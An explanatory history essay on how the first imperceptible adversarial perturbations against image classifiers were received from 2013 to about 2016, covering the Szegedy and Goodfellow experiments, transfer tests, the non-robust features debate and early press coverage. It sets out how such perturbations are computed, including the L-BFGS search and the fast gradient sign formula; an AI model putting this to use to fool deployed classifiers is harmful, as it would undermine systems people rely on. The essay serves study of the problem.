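# How the first imperceptible adversarial perturbations were received: as a curiosity, a flaw or a security threat

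## What the first experiments showed

As the term was used in 2013, an adversarial example is an image that a program classifies correctly until someone changes its pixels by an amount too small to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, made the effect widely known by showing that a leading image-recognition network could be made to label a school bus an ostrich. Over the next three years, readers disagreed about what the same few experiments meant. Some thought the result was a quirk of the mathematics that produced it, some saw evidence that such networks process images differently from people, and others saw a weakness that an attacker could use.

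### Image classifiers around 2013

A classifier is a learned program that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. It receives an image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. From these numbers it computes a score for each class, such as "school bus" or "ostrich", and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores are usually probabilities, and researchers call the highest one the classifier's confidence.

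A neural network learns how to turn pixels into scores from examples, not from rules that someone wrote. It computes the scores in layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and passes them through a simple function. A deep network has many such layers, and its weights, or parameters, can number in the millions. During training, an algorithm goes through labelled images and computes the loss, a number that is large when the network gives a wrong class a high score. It then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. The same calculation can be applied to the pixels while the parameters stay fixed. It then shows how to change the image to increase the loss and push the network towards a wrong answer.

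The standard benchmark for image recognition was ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. They ranked entrants by top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right class is not among the program's five best guesses. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won, and 6.7% in 2014 for GoogLeNet (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, had two people learn the categories and take the test. Their errors were 5.1% and about 12%.

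This progress made it possible for a strange error to be surprising. Ian Goodfellow (2018), one of Szegedy's co-authors, recalled in the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that until about 2013 most researchers had no interest in adversarial examples "because mistakes were the rule, not the exception". When a program fails on a quarter of all pictures, one more failure teaches researchers little. His date for "human-level performance" is somewhat early for ImageNet. He and colleagues (2015) published the first result below the human error rate of 5.1% in February 2015, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, and added that it did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. The date fits better for reading street addresses, recognising faces and solving CAPTCHAs (the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots), which Goodfellow (2016) also names in *Adversarial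 Examples and Adversarial Training*.

Few people at the time dwelt on a limit of those scores. Contest organisers draw the test images from the same source as the training images, so a low error rate measures performance on more pictures of that kind, not on pictures that someone has deliberately constructed. The 2013 result was still hard to dismiss on these grounds because the constructed pictures differed so little from ordinary ones.

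### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues reported two findings, the second of which was about adversarial perturbations. The first concerned the units in a network's upper layers, which are the individual numbers each layer passes on. Researchers had been collecting the images that most strongly activated a single unit. When those images shared a nameable feature, such as white flowers, they concluded that the unit represented that feature. Szegedy and colleagues found that random mixtures of units gave collections just as easy to name, so the meaning seemed to lie in the whole layer rather than in individual units.

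Their other finding contradicted the smoothness assumption, which holds that a network that recognises a photograph of a dog should also recognise every image that differs from it only slightly, since tiny changes to pixels do not turn a dog into something else. Random noise is a poor test of this assumption because an image can change in far too many directions, so Szegedy and colleagues searched for the direction most likely to cause an error.

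Write x for the image, with each pixel value scaled to lie between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), and f(x) for the class that the network assigns to it. The experimenter picks a wrong class l. The perturbation r is the set of small changes to be found, one for each of the m pixel values. The problem is then:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The quantity ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary geometric length of r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The condition f(x + r) = l means that the network must give the chosen wrong answer. The last condition, the "box", keeps every pixel between black and white so that the result is a valid image. Minimizing ‖r‖₂ under these conditions means finding the picture nearest to the original that the network classifies as an ostrich.

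Solving this exactly is hard, partly because the condition on f is all or nothing. An image that is nearly an ostrich to the network and one that is nowhere close both simply fail it, and a search gets no hint about which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with the network's loss, which changes gradually:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss term pulls the image towards class l, and the other term penalises every change with a weight c. If c is high, the image barely moves and keeps its old class. If c is low, the image reaches the new class but changes more than it needs to. Szegedy and colleagues tried different values of c to find the one where the changes were just enough. For each value they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that follows the gradient, estimates curvature from its recent steps and keeps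 every variable within set limits. A network's loss has many local minima, and the algorithm can settle in one that is not the lowest. The published distances are therefore upper bounds on the smallest change that would work for each image. The search also needs the network's parameters to compute the gradient.

The researchers searched for small changes that would make AlexNet classify photographs of other things as "ostrich, *Struthio camelus*". The network classified every altered photograph as an ostrich. The researchers stated that they had chosen the printed examples strictly at random; a few hand-picked successes would have been much weaker evidence. The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, √(Σrᵢ²/m), was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this is a change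 of less than two steps.

Szegedy and his colleagues repeated the search for adversarial examples on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with networks they had trained themselves. The average distortion needed to fool a network was 0.058 for one with two hidden layers of 100 units and 0.065 for one with two layers of 200 units. Both networks classified unaltered digits well, with errors of about 1.6% and 1.5%. The researchers also trained a car detector on top of a much larger network that had learned from ten million images taken from YouTube. Small changes to the images made the detector miss cars it had recognised before. In every network, and for every image they tried, the search found an adversarial example close to the original.

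The word "imperceptible" fits the photographs much better than the MNIST digits. The MNIST distortions are about ten times the AlexNet figure, or some 15 to 17 steps out of 255, on digits that are nearly pure black and white. The abstract in the preprint's public listing uses "imperceptible", while the abstract printed on the paper itself uses "hardly perceptible". Szegedy and colleagues printed the pictures and reported the size of the distortion, but they did not test whether people could see it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi suggested trying the images on paid online volunteers when he presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, according to his *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"* (2014).

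Szegedy and colleagues presented these results as a discovery about what networks learn, and their argument did not involve an attacker with a motive. They wrote of "intrinsic blind spots" and of properties that were "intriguing" or counter-intuitive, and they asked how a network that does so well on new images can fail on images that look the same. They suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image, just as there are rational numbers close to every point on the number line.

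They also thought adversarial examples could be used to improve training. Developers already added shifted and stretched copies of images to the training data, and adversarial examples looked like a more efficient supplement because each one is an input the network gets wrong. In a preliminary trial on MNIST, they continually added new adversarial examples to the training data of a small network and brought its error on normal digits below 1.2%. The same network had an error of 1.6% with a conventional penalty on large weights and about 1.3% with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training, so the gain over dropout was slight.

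### Publication and the name

In an undated interview published by the data-labelling company Scale AI, Szegedy said he had come across adversarial examples in 2011 and set them aside for almost two years. He and his manager had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he never got round to writing it. Then Wojciech Zaremba proposed a joint paper on assorted odd properties of networks. Several contributors withdrew material they no longer found interesting enough, so adversarial examples ended up filling most of the paper, though its title does not mention them. The interviewer, Scale's chief executive Alexandr Wang, remarked that the title made the discovery sound like a "curiosity". By Szegedy's account, that was an accident of how the paper came together.

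The earliest written record of the work that Goodfellow has is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The preprint went online on 21 December 2013, and the last of its three revisions is dated 19 February 2014. In April 2014 the paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), then in its second year. ICLR's *Conference Program* (2014) lists it as a poster for the evening of 15 April, not a talk. Ten years later, ICLR (2024) named the paper runner-up for the conference's first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on attacks and defences.

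Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that security researchers had been getting altered messages past spam filters in published experiments since 2004. Battista Biggio's gradient-based attacks came out a few months before the Szegedy preprint.

Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper. At first it meant only a correctly classified input with a tiny, deliberately chosen change, but the name suggests an opponent, which may have led later readers to think about security. Usage has since widened, and by 2018 Goodfellow preferred to apply the term to any input that someone designs to cause a mistake, whether or not the change is small. He counted a photograph he had taken of an apple in a mesh bag as an adversarial example.

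### The fast gradient sign method and the panda

The L-BFGS search was expensive, because every picture needed an optimisation run of its own. In December 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with one line:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the cost and ∇ₓJ the gradient of the cost with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to its sign, +1 or −1, and ε is a small fixed number. The perturbation η, which the 2013 paper called r, moves every pixel value up or down by ε.

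The formula assumes that no pixel value may change by more than ε. For small changes, the network's loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change multiplied by the slope of the loss at that pixel. This sum is largest when every pixel changes by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, which then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. A photograph has so many pixels that this rise can be large even when ε is tiny. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues called the technique the fast gradient sign method.

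The 2013 method searches for the smallest change to the input that produces a chosen wrong answer. The 2014 method instead fixes the size of the change in advance and pushes the input away from the right answer, without targeting a particular wrong one.

GoogLeNet correctly classified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After Goodfellow and colleagues added a perturbation with ε = 0.007, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Their figure shows the perturbation's pattern of signs between the two pictures. The pattern looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. The figure became the standard illustration of the subject, and some accounts treat it as part of the original discovery. TDWI's *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?* (2026), for instance, dates the panda result to 2013, a year too early, and gets the animal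 wrong.

Goodfellow and colleagues chose the value 0.007 to match the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, one step on the scale from 0 to 255, after GoogLeNet's conversion of the image to real numbers. They argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences finer than its sensor or file format can record. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow later explained that he made the change on 32-bit numbers inside the computer, and that it was too small to alter the 8-bit picture in the publication. The two printed pandas are therefore identical. The perturbation would also be lost if the image were saved as an ordinary file, which gave sceptics an objection.

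Other results in the paper used much larger changes. At ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a similar network got 87.15% wrong at ε = 0.1. The changes to the digits were easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended them on the ground that each pixel of a digit means "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Within a year of the first preprint, some experiments thus no longer required a change to be invisible, as long as it left the right answer the same.

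"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also explored using adversarial examples to improve training, and its fast gradient sign method could generate new ones quickly enough to use at every step. When adversarial examples contributed half of the training loss, a maxout network's error on normal digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.

### Three readings of the result

The experiments left open how much the effect mattered. Answers from 2014 to 2016 fall into three groups, which differ on whether the effect carries over from one model to another, whether it also occurs in people, and whether an outsider could exploit it.

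On the artifact reading, adversarial examples are a by-product of the training run, the search or the number format, and are poor evidence of how a network behaves in normal use. This is a natural first reaction, because the search uses the inner workings of one network to find an input that a camera would be unlikely to produce, and the panda's perturbation was about as small as an image file can store. If this reading is right, a perturbation made for one network should not affect another with different parameters. It should not affect people either, since they had no part in that training run. Outsiders should be unable to exploit it, because they would need the exact network and a way to feed numbers directly into it.

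The perception reading takes adversarial examples as a sign that networks recognise things by different means than people do. Shalizi argued in his notes that because two images that people cannot tell apart are far apart for the network, the features people perceive must be very different from the ones the network computes. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on ordinary data but exposed as a fake elsewhere. If this reading is right, adversarial examples should transfer, meaning that an example made for one model tends to fool another trained separately, because networks that learn from similar pictures probably come to rely on similar cues. People should also be immune to them, or nearly so. The reading implies nothing about attackers, since a network and a person can see differently without anyone exploiting the difference.

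The security reading treats adversarial examples as a weakness that an attacker could exploit in a working system. This view was slow to gain acceptance. In the keynote lecture *Wild Patterns*, Biggio (2025) recalled that such attacks "seemed a toy/academic issue at the beginning". Of the three readings, this one requires the strongest evidence. Companies do not give strangers their models' parameters, so the attack has to work without them, through transfer or some other method. The altered image must also still fool the classifier after any intermediate step, such as file conversion, printing or photography. Human perception matters less here, because the attack only requires that nobody who looks at the image notices something wrong in time to act.

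The perception and security readings can both be true, but the strong form of the artifact reading is incompatible with either. The artifact reading is also the easiest to test, by trying a perturbation made for one network on another. Szegedy and colleagues had already done this, and they wrote in their abstract that the perturbations are "not a random artifact of learning".

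## Were they an artifact of the search?

The phrase "not a random artifact of learning" rules out less than it seems to, because a sceptic could call adversarial examples an artifact for three reasons, each of which needs its own test. They might be accidents of one training run that would vanish if someone retrained the network. They might be products of a search that never happens in nature, so that no camera would ever capture such a picture. Or they might depend on number precision, since the change to the panda image was smaller than an image file can store.

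### Accidents of one training run

Szegedy and colleagues checked whether the perturbations were accidents of training by testing images altered to fool one classifier on others. They trained six classifiers on the MNIST digits. Three were linear, scoring each class with a single weighted sum of the pixels, and differed only in how heavily training penalised large weights. Two were small networks with two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one and 200 in the other. The sixth used an autoencoder, a network that first learns to reproduce its input.

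For each classifier, the researchers altered the training digits just enough to make it misclassify them all, then gave the same altered digits to the other five. The table shows the percentage of digits each classifier got wrong. The numbers in brackets are the average distortion on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Digits altered to fool | Linear, light penalty | Linear, medium penalty | Linear, heavy penalty | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder |
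|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light penalty (0.062) | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, medium penalty (0.1) | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, heavy penalty (0.14) | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| 100-unit network (0.058) | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 200-unit network (0.065) | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder (0.086) | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
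| *Random noise (0.1)* | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| *Random noise (0.3)* | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| *No alteration* | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

When digits altered to fool one model were tested on the others, error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%. Digits altered for the heavily penalised linear classifier fooled the 100-unit network almost half the time. Digits altered for the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network only 6.6% of the time, although the two had the same design and training data. The heavily penalised linear classifier got 21.1% of those same digits wrong, but it also gets 21.2% of unaltered digits wrong, so the alterations did not transfer to it.

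The alterations that transferred best were also the largest, which explains part of the spread, but size cannot explain all of it. Random noise of 0.3 is more than twice as large as any of the adversarial distortions, yet it made the 100-unit and 200-unit networks fail on only about 5% of digits. The digits altered for the heavily penalised linear classifier, with a distortion of 0.14, made the same two networks fail on 48.1% and 47%.

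A figure in the paper makes the same comparison with pictures. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the digits hard for a person to read, but it left 51% accuracy. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 left 0%. (Shalizi's slides give the noise as 0.1, but noise of that size barely affects the networks in the table.)

Geometry accounts for much of this difference. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a length of about √784, or 28. That length is spread over 784 independent directions, so the noise typically moves the image by about 1 along any one of them. An adversarial change of 0.06 per pixel has a length of only 0.06 × 28, or about 1.7, but all of it lies along the direction the search found, so it moves the image farther in that direction than the noise typically does.

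The six classifiers had all learned from the same digits, so quirks in those digits could still have caused the shared errors. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves, A and B. They trained two networks on half A, one with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units and one with layers of 123 and 456. They trained another 100-100 network on half B. This time they altered the test digits, which none of the networks had seen. They repeated the comparison after enlarging each alteration from about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing its direction. Each cell below gives the percentage of errors at the original size, then after enlargement.

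| Digits altered to fool | 100-100 network, half A | 123-456 network, half A | 100-100 network, half B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100 network, half A | 100 / 100 | 26.2 / 98 | 5.9 / 43 |
| 123-456 network, half A | 6.25 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 5.1 / 22 |
| 100-100 network, half B | 8.2 / 27 | 8.2 / 50 | 100 / 100 |
| *Random noise of the same size* | 2.2 / 2.6 | 2.6 / 2.8 | 2.4 / 2.7 |

All three networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits. The smallest alterations made for a network trained on one half of the data raised the error rate of networks trained on the other half to between 5.1% and 8.2%. That is two to four times the rate for random noise, but the networks still classified more than nine in ten of the altered digits correctly. Enlarged alterations fooled networks trained on the other half 22% to 50% of the time, while noise of the same size caused errors less than 3% of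 the time. Enlarged alterations made for one of the two networks trained on half A almost always fooled the other.

The low rates are partly a result of how the search works. It stops at the nearest point where the answer of the network being searched changes, and a second network's answer may not change until slightly further in the same direction. A slightly larger perturbation can therefore change both answers.

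An accident of one training run should also average out over several runs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in *Explaining and Harnessing* (2014) with twelve digit-classifying networks that differed only in their starting weights and other random choices during training. Together, the twelve misclassified 91.1% of digits when the alteration targeted the whole group and 87.9% when it targeted only one member. The alterations were large and visible (ε = 0.25), so the test is weak evidence about imperceptible ones. Goodfellow later reported that averaging over several views of the same image did not solve the problem either.

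Retraining a network neither removes its adversarial examples nor makes the old ones harmless. But the smallest perturbations, which made the discovery famous, depended heavily on the network they were made for. The networks trained on separate halves of MNIST also learned from samples of the same source, so they may have shared an error or both learned something true about the digits.

### Number precision

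The objection about number precision holds for the panda, because saving an image as an ordinary file rounds every pixel value to a whole step, which would erase the alteration. It fails for the 2013 photographs that AlexNet misclassified as ostriches, whose average distortion was about 1.7 steps. Rounding moves a value by at most half a step and typically by about 0.3 steps, roughly a sixth of that distortion. Rounding errors also point in no particular direction, so they act like very faint random noise. Pixels that had changed by less than half a step would lose their change, but most of the perturbation should survive. The alterations to the MNIST digits, which averaged from about 15 to 36 steps depending on the classifier, were much too large for rounding to erase. Perturbations are much less likely to survive being photographed than being saved to a file.

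Even the panda example reflects at least partly a flaw in the classifier, because a network that changes its answer over so small a difference is unstable, whether or not any real image file would trigger the change.

### Too rare to matter

A more serious objection accepts that the altered images exist and can be saved, but holds that they do not matter because nothing except a deliberate search produces them. Training and testing both aim at a low average error, which statisticians call the risk:

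R(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y)

The risk is the probability that the classifier f gives a wrong answer for an image x with correct label y, when the image comes from the usual source. A set of images with probability zero adds nothing to the risk, however many images it contains. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which have zero probability of being picked at random from the line. If adversarial examples also have probability zero, the error on the test set accurately measures the error rate users will experience.

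Shalizi's reading group at Carnegie Mellon discussed this, and according to his notes, Ryan Tibshirani suspected a lack of stability, meaning that adding or removing one training picture of a dog must change the classifier a great deal near that dog. Shalizi answered that the usual theory of stability concerns the risk, which is an average and therefore smoother than the classifier. Martin Azizyan added that a classifier could always be wrong on a dense set of images without any effect on its risk. Shalizi agreed, but wished good luck to anyone who tried to prove there is a "countable dense subset of adversarial dogs".

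The comparison with the rational numbers fails if taken literally. A network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so if "ostrich" clearly has the highest score for one image, it also has the highest score for every image close enough to it. Each adversarial example therefore lies inside a small region of others, whereas the rational numbers do not fill any interval. Such regions can still be very improbable, and Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur. They imagined scattered pockets of low probability, while Goodfellow and colleagues thought the misclassified regions were broad and attributed them to networks behaving too linearly.

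Another member of the group, David Choi, wondered whether the effect might be common to all very high-dimensional spaces, where most of the volume of a solid body lies close to its surface. In a ball with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, 99.96% of the volume lies within the outermost 1% of the radius. If the set of images that a classifier labels "dog" resembles such a body, almost every image in the set is close to the edge unless the classifier leaves a wide margin. The search would then only reveal errors that already existed because of the geometry. Choi's suggestion does not explain transfer, though, because two classifiers could both have an edge close to the same image but in different directions. It also assumes that images fill the space evenly, which photographs do not.

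Shalizi himself guessed that the network was doing exactly what it was trained to do. Training rewards correct answers on pictures like those in the collection, but even ten million pictures leave wide gaps around each one, and training does not encourage consistent answers inside those gaps. He wondered whether developers simply needed far more images. He also doubted that training on adversarial examples would remove the problem, since it might only move the errors elsewhere.

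These arguments explain how a network can have a low test error and still fail close to every test image, but they do not show that the failures are harmless. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow accepted that such images are very unlikely to occur naturally, but pointed out that they do occur when there is an adversary, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter. The risk R(f) assumes that images are drawn without regard to whether the classifier fails, whereas an adversary can run the search to find images that make it fail. Rarity is therefore a good argument only about ordinary use. Goodfellow also argued that adversarial examples matter even without an adversary, because training on them lowers the error on unaltered digits, though the gain in the maxout experiment was small.

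Neocleous and Schizas doubted how far the 2013 result generalised. In *On the Claim for the Existence of "Adversarial Examples" in Deep Learning*, presented at a 2014 conference on neural computation, they called the claim premature. Szegedy and colleagues had tested only feedforward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without looping back, whereas the brain is full of loops. Neocleous and Schizas added that no number of simulations could show that every network has such blind spots, and asked for a mathematical proof. They also noted that when many people misjudge an image, some still get it right, and they expected that researchers could find networks that classify adversarial examples correctly.

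This was a fair point about how widely the effect had been tested, but Neocleous and Schizas ran no experiments of their own, and they demanded more than the original claim required. Szegedy and colleagues had called adversarial examples only "somewhat universal", and one vulnerable network in a working product is enough to cause trouble. Neocleous and Schizas still took the problem seriously. They described a self-driving car failing to see a pedestrian and a diagnostic system reporting a nonexistent cancer, and they feared that the discovery might hold back neural networks as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's criticism had in the 1960s.

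### Whether the perturbations carry a real signal

Adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on different images of digits, which suggests that both networks had learned something from the digits themselves. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks learn patterns that really help to tell the classes apart but that a tiny change can reverse.

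They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. In a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

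A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. A dog's ears are probably a robust feature, because invisible changes can't remove them. A faint texture across the whole picture might be just as informative in ordinary photographs, but an equally faint opposite texture would cancel it. Training rewards the use of any feature that helps predict the label, so it doesn't favor the ears over the texture.

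To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. They took an image, such as a photograph of a dog, and chose a new class, such as "cat". They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then added it to the training set with the label "cat", though it still looked like a dog. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. If the perturbations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network could only have guessed.

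When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the new network correctly classified 63.3% of the normal CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it reached 87.9%. Networks trained on the original data scored 95.3% and 96.6% on the two datasets.

In a stricter version, Ilyas and colleagues gave each class one fixed wrong label, so that every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that relied on the dog's visible shape would then call normal dogs cats. Accuracy was lower but still far above chance, at 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. The network had evidently learned from the perturbations despite the misleading visible shapes.

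The result with fixed labels also addresses an objection that Gabriel Goh raised in a set of comments on the paper published by the online journal *Distill*. When the new labels are random, they have no overall connection with the visible features. A perturbation towards "cat" may then strengthen the visible cat-like features very slightly, and a network could learn from that without using any hidden pattern. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that such leakage is possible, but replied that it cannot explain the result with fixed labels, because slightly stronger cat-like features cannot outweigh a fully visible dog.

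In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. They started with a network trained to resist adversarial examples. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until the resistant network's last internal layer responded to both in nearly the same way. The adjusted image then contained mainly the features that the resistant network used. A new network given ordinary training on these images was accurate and considerably harder to fool. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was still accurate but had almost no resistance. How vulnerable a network was after ordinary training therefore depended on the data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that vulnerability is an accident of training.

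Preetum Nakkiran's comment in *Distill*, "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", showed the limits of this conclusion. He constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but, by design, not others. New networks trained on those examples did not learn to classify normal images. He also made a dataset of simple squares on which networks became vulnerable only when some training labels were wrong or the network had overfitted, memorising details of its training data that do not hold elsewhere.

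Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant only that fixing the bugs would not make all adversarial examples disappear, so some could still be bugs. They also saw Nakkiran's first result as support for their explanation of transfer. In their own experiments, the types of network that learned most from the mislabelled images were also most easily fooled by examples made for the original network. Nakkiran's examples fitted this trend, since they did not transfer and a new network learned nothing from them.

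Eric Wallace offered another interpretation in the same discussion. Because the first network chooses the perturbations, the new network might be picking up what the first had learned, a process called distillation. Wallace showed that networks can learn a surprising amount from other kinds of wrongly labelled data, even digits from pictures of clothing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network could not be copying the old one's weights, because the experiment also worked between networks of different designs, and that any features it copied had to be useful on normal images, or it would have failed the test. The reply is convincing about the features' usefulness, but it leaves open whether they belong to the things in the photographs or to the way deep networks process pictures.

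### Useful patterns that may still be artifacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) accepted that the features behind adversarial examples are more than noise that networks had memorised from one training set. But he argued that this doesn't settle whether the features are real, because an artifact can also help with prediction. A lens flare, the streak of light that appears when a camera points towards the sun, is a good clue to where the sun is, but there is no streak in the sky. He also gives the example of the Gibbs phenomenon, in which approximating a sharp edge with a limited number of smooth waves produces a ripple beside it. The ripple reliably marks the edge, but it comes entirely from the approximation.

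Buckner connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, the practice of drawing general conclusions from observed cases. Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future time t and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", yet only the second seems reasonable to expect. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had given people a sense of similarity that picks out useful properties such as green. Buckner points out that this gives people a reason to trust the features they notice, but no reason to reject useful ones they cannot notice. If a network predicts how proteins fold from patterns that no person can grasp, scientists must decide whether it has found a property of proteins or an artifact, like a lens flare. He concludes that machine learning needs a theory of its own artifacts.

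At first, calling the perturbations an artifact meant that they were flukes that revealed nothing about ordinary images. The mislabelling experiment is strong evidence against that view. But in Buckner's sense, a perturbation could transfer between networks and carry information about the correct class, and still be an artifact of deep learning as a method. Better test scores cannot settle whether something is an artifact in this sense, because a useful artifact improves them too.

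Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is now a common starting point, sometimes in a stronger form than they defended. *Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on faster training for robust networks, attributes vulnerability primarily to reliance on non-robust features rather than to encoding errors. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) gives more weight to Nakkiran's objection. It separates adversarial examples that add or remove features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which do not directly use such features and appear to be blind spots of one set of weights. The original view of adversarial examples as artifacts fits these bugs well. Transfer is a rough way to tell the two kinds apart, because new networks learned nothing from Nakkiran's non-transferring examples, and a perturbation that fools many separately trained networks is unlikely to be a quirk of any one of them.

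## A flaw of deep learning or of all learned classifiers?

A perturbation that fools several separately trained networks suggests a weakness that extends beyond any one of them, but at first nobody had shown how far. When the result reached a general audience in May 2014, most writers treated it as a defect of deep learning. Within about a year, three researchers who worked on deep networks replied that much simpler classifiers fail in the same way.

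### The news reaches programmers

Mike James covered the discovery in the online magazine I Programmer on 27 May 2014, five months after the preprint. He called it perhaps the biggest news about neural networks since backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients for training. He concluded that nobody could rely on such networks in safety-critical systems.

The same day, mikejuk (2014) posted *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net* on Slashdot, a discussion site popular with programmers, and asked what would happen if a self-driving car's network mistook a pedestrian for clear road. The word "every" in the headline went beyond the evidence, since Szegedy and colleagues had studied only some networks.

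The post drew 230 comments. Many readers brought up optical illusions, and others looked for reasons not to worry. One argued that a car's camera takes many pictures a second, so the next frames would correct a misleading one within milliseconds. This correction would help against a rare accident, but it might not help against someone who alters every frame. Two readers objected that Google's self-driving cars, as far as they knew, did not use neural networks.

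A reader called radtea was not surprised that "non-linear classifiers behave non-linearly", and thought the interesting question was how large and how densely packed the blind spots were. Another, Jodka, guessed that the effect was common to classification in general, and compared it to Netflix's contest to predict users' film ratings, in which entrants had trouble with a few particular films, notably *Napoleon Dynamite*. The comparison is loose, because people can easily classify the altered photographs, but specialists would later defend Jodka's view. A third reader, biodata, proposed combining neural networks with other methods that had different blind spots, but nobody in the thread could say whether such methods existed.

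In June the data-science news site KDnuggets published *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* by Ran Bi (2014), a master's student at New York University. Bi suggested that all neural networks might have the flaw, and possibly the human brain too, and imagined the consequences for criminal detection, security devices and banking. Vice called the effect a design flaw at the core of probably every image-recognising network, and said that laboratories would have to retrain their systems. It also said that neural networks, unlike other kinds of machine learning, work with unlabelled data. This was wrong for AlexNet and the digit classifiers, which had learned from labelled pictures, and it made the networks seem more different from older methods than they were.

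On 9 June, Adrian Rosebrock used the paper to argue against deep-learning hype in a post on the computer-vision blog PyImageSearch (2014). He described a series of fashions in machine learning: the perceptron of 1958, support vector machines in the 1990s, then random forests, on which he had written his dissertation. (A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest margin it can find, and a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees.) He saw deep learning as the latest fashion and the paper as having found a "gaping hole" in it. Rosebrock concluded that methods which learn from raw pixels still had a long way to go.

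Below Rosebrock's attack on deep learning, a reader then asked whether adversarial images would also defeat support vector machines. He suspected they would, and said they could be made by changing the image to maximise the support vector machine's loss instead of the network's. Another reader wondered about replacing raw pixels with a more abstract description of the image, and Rosebrock replied that models using hand-designed features could be confused too.

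### The linear classifiers in the first paper

Rosebrock was guessing, but Szegedy and colleagues had already tested three classifiers that were not deep, the linear softmax classifiers in their digit experiments. They found adversarial examples for all three, including one whose penalty on large weights they had set extremely high to see whether such examples would still exist. As the penalty increased, the distortion needed rose from 0.062 to 0.14, and the error on normal test digits rose from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%.

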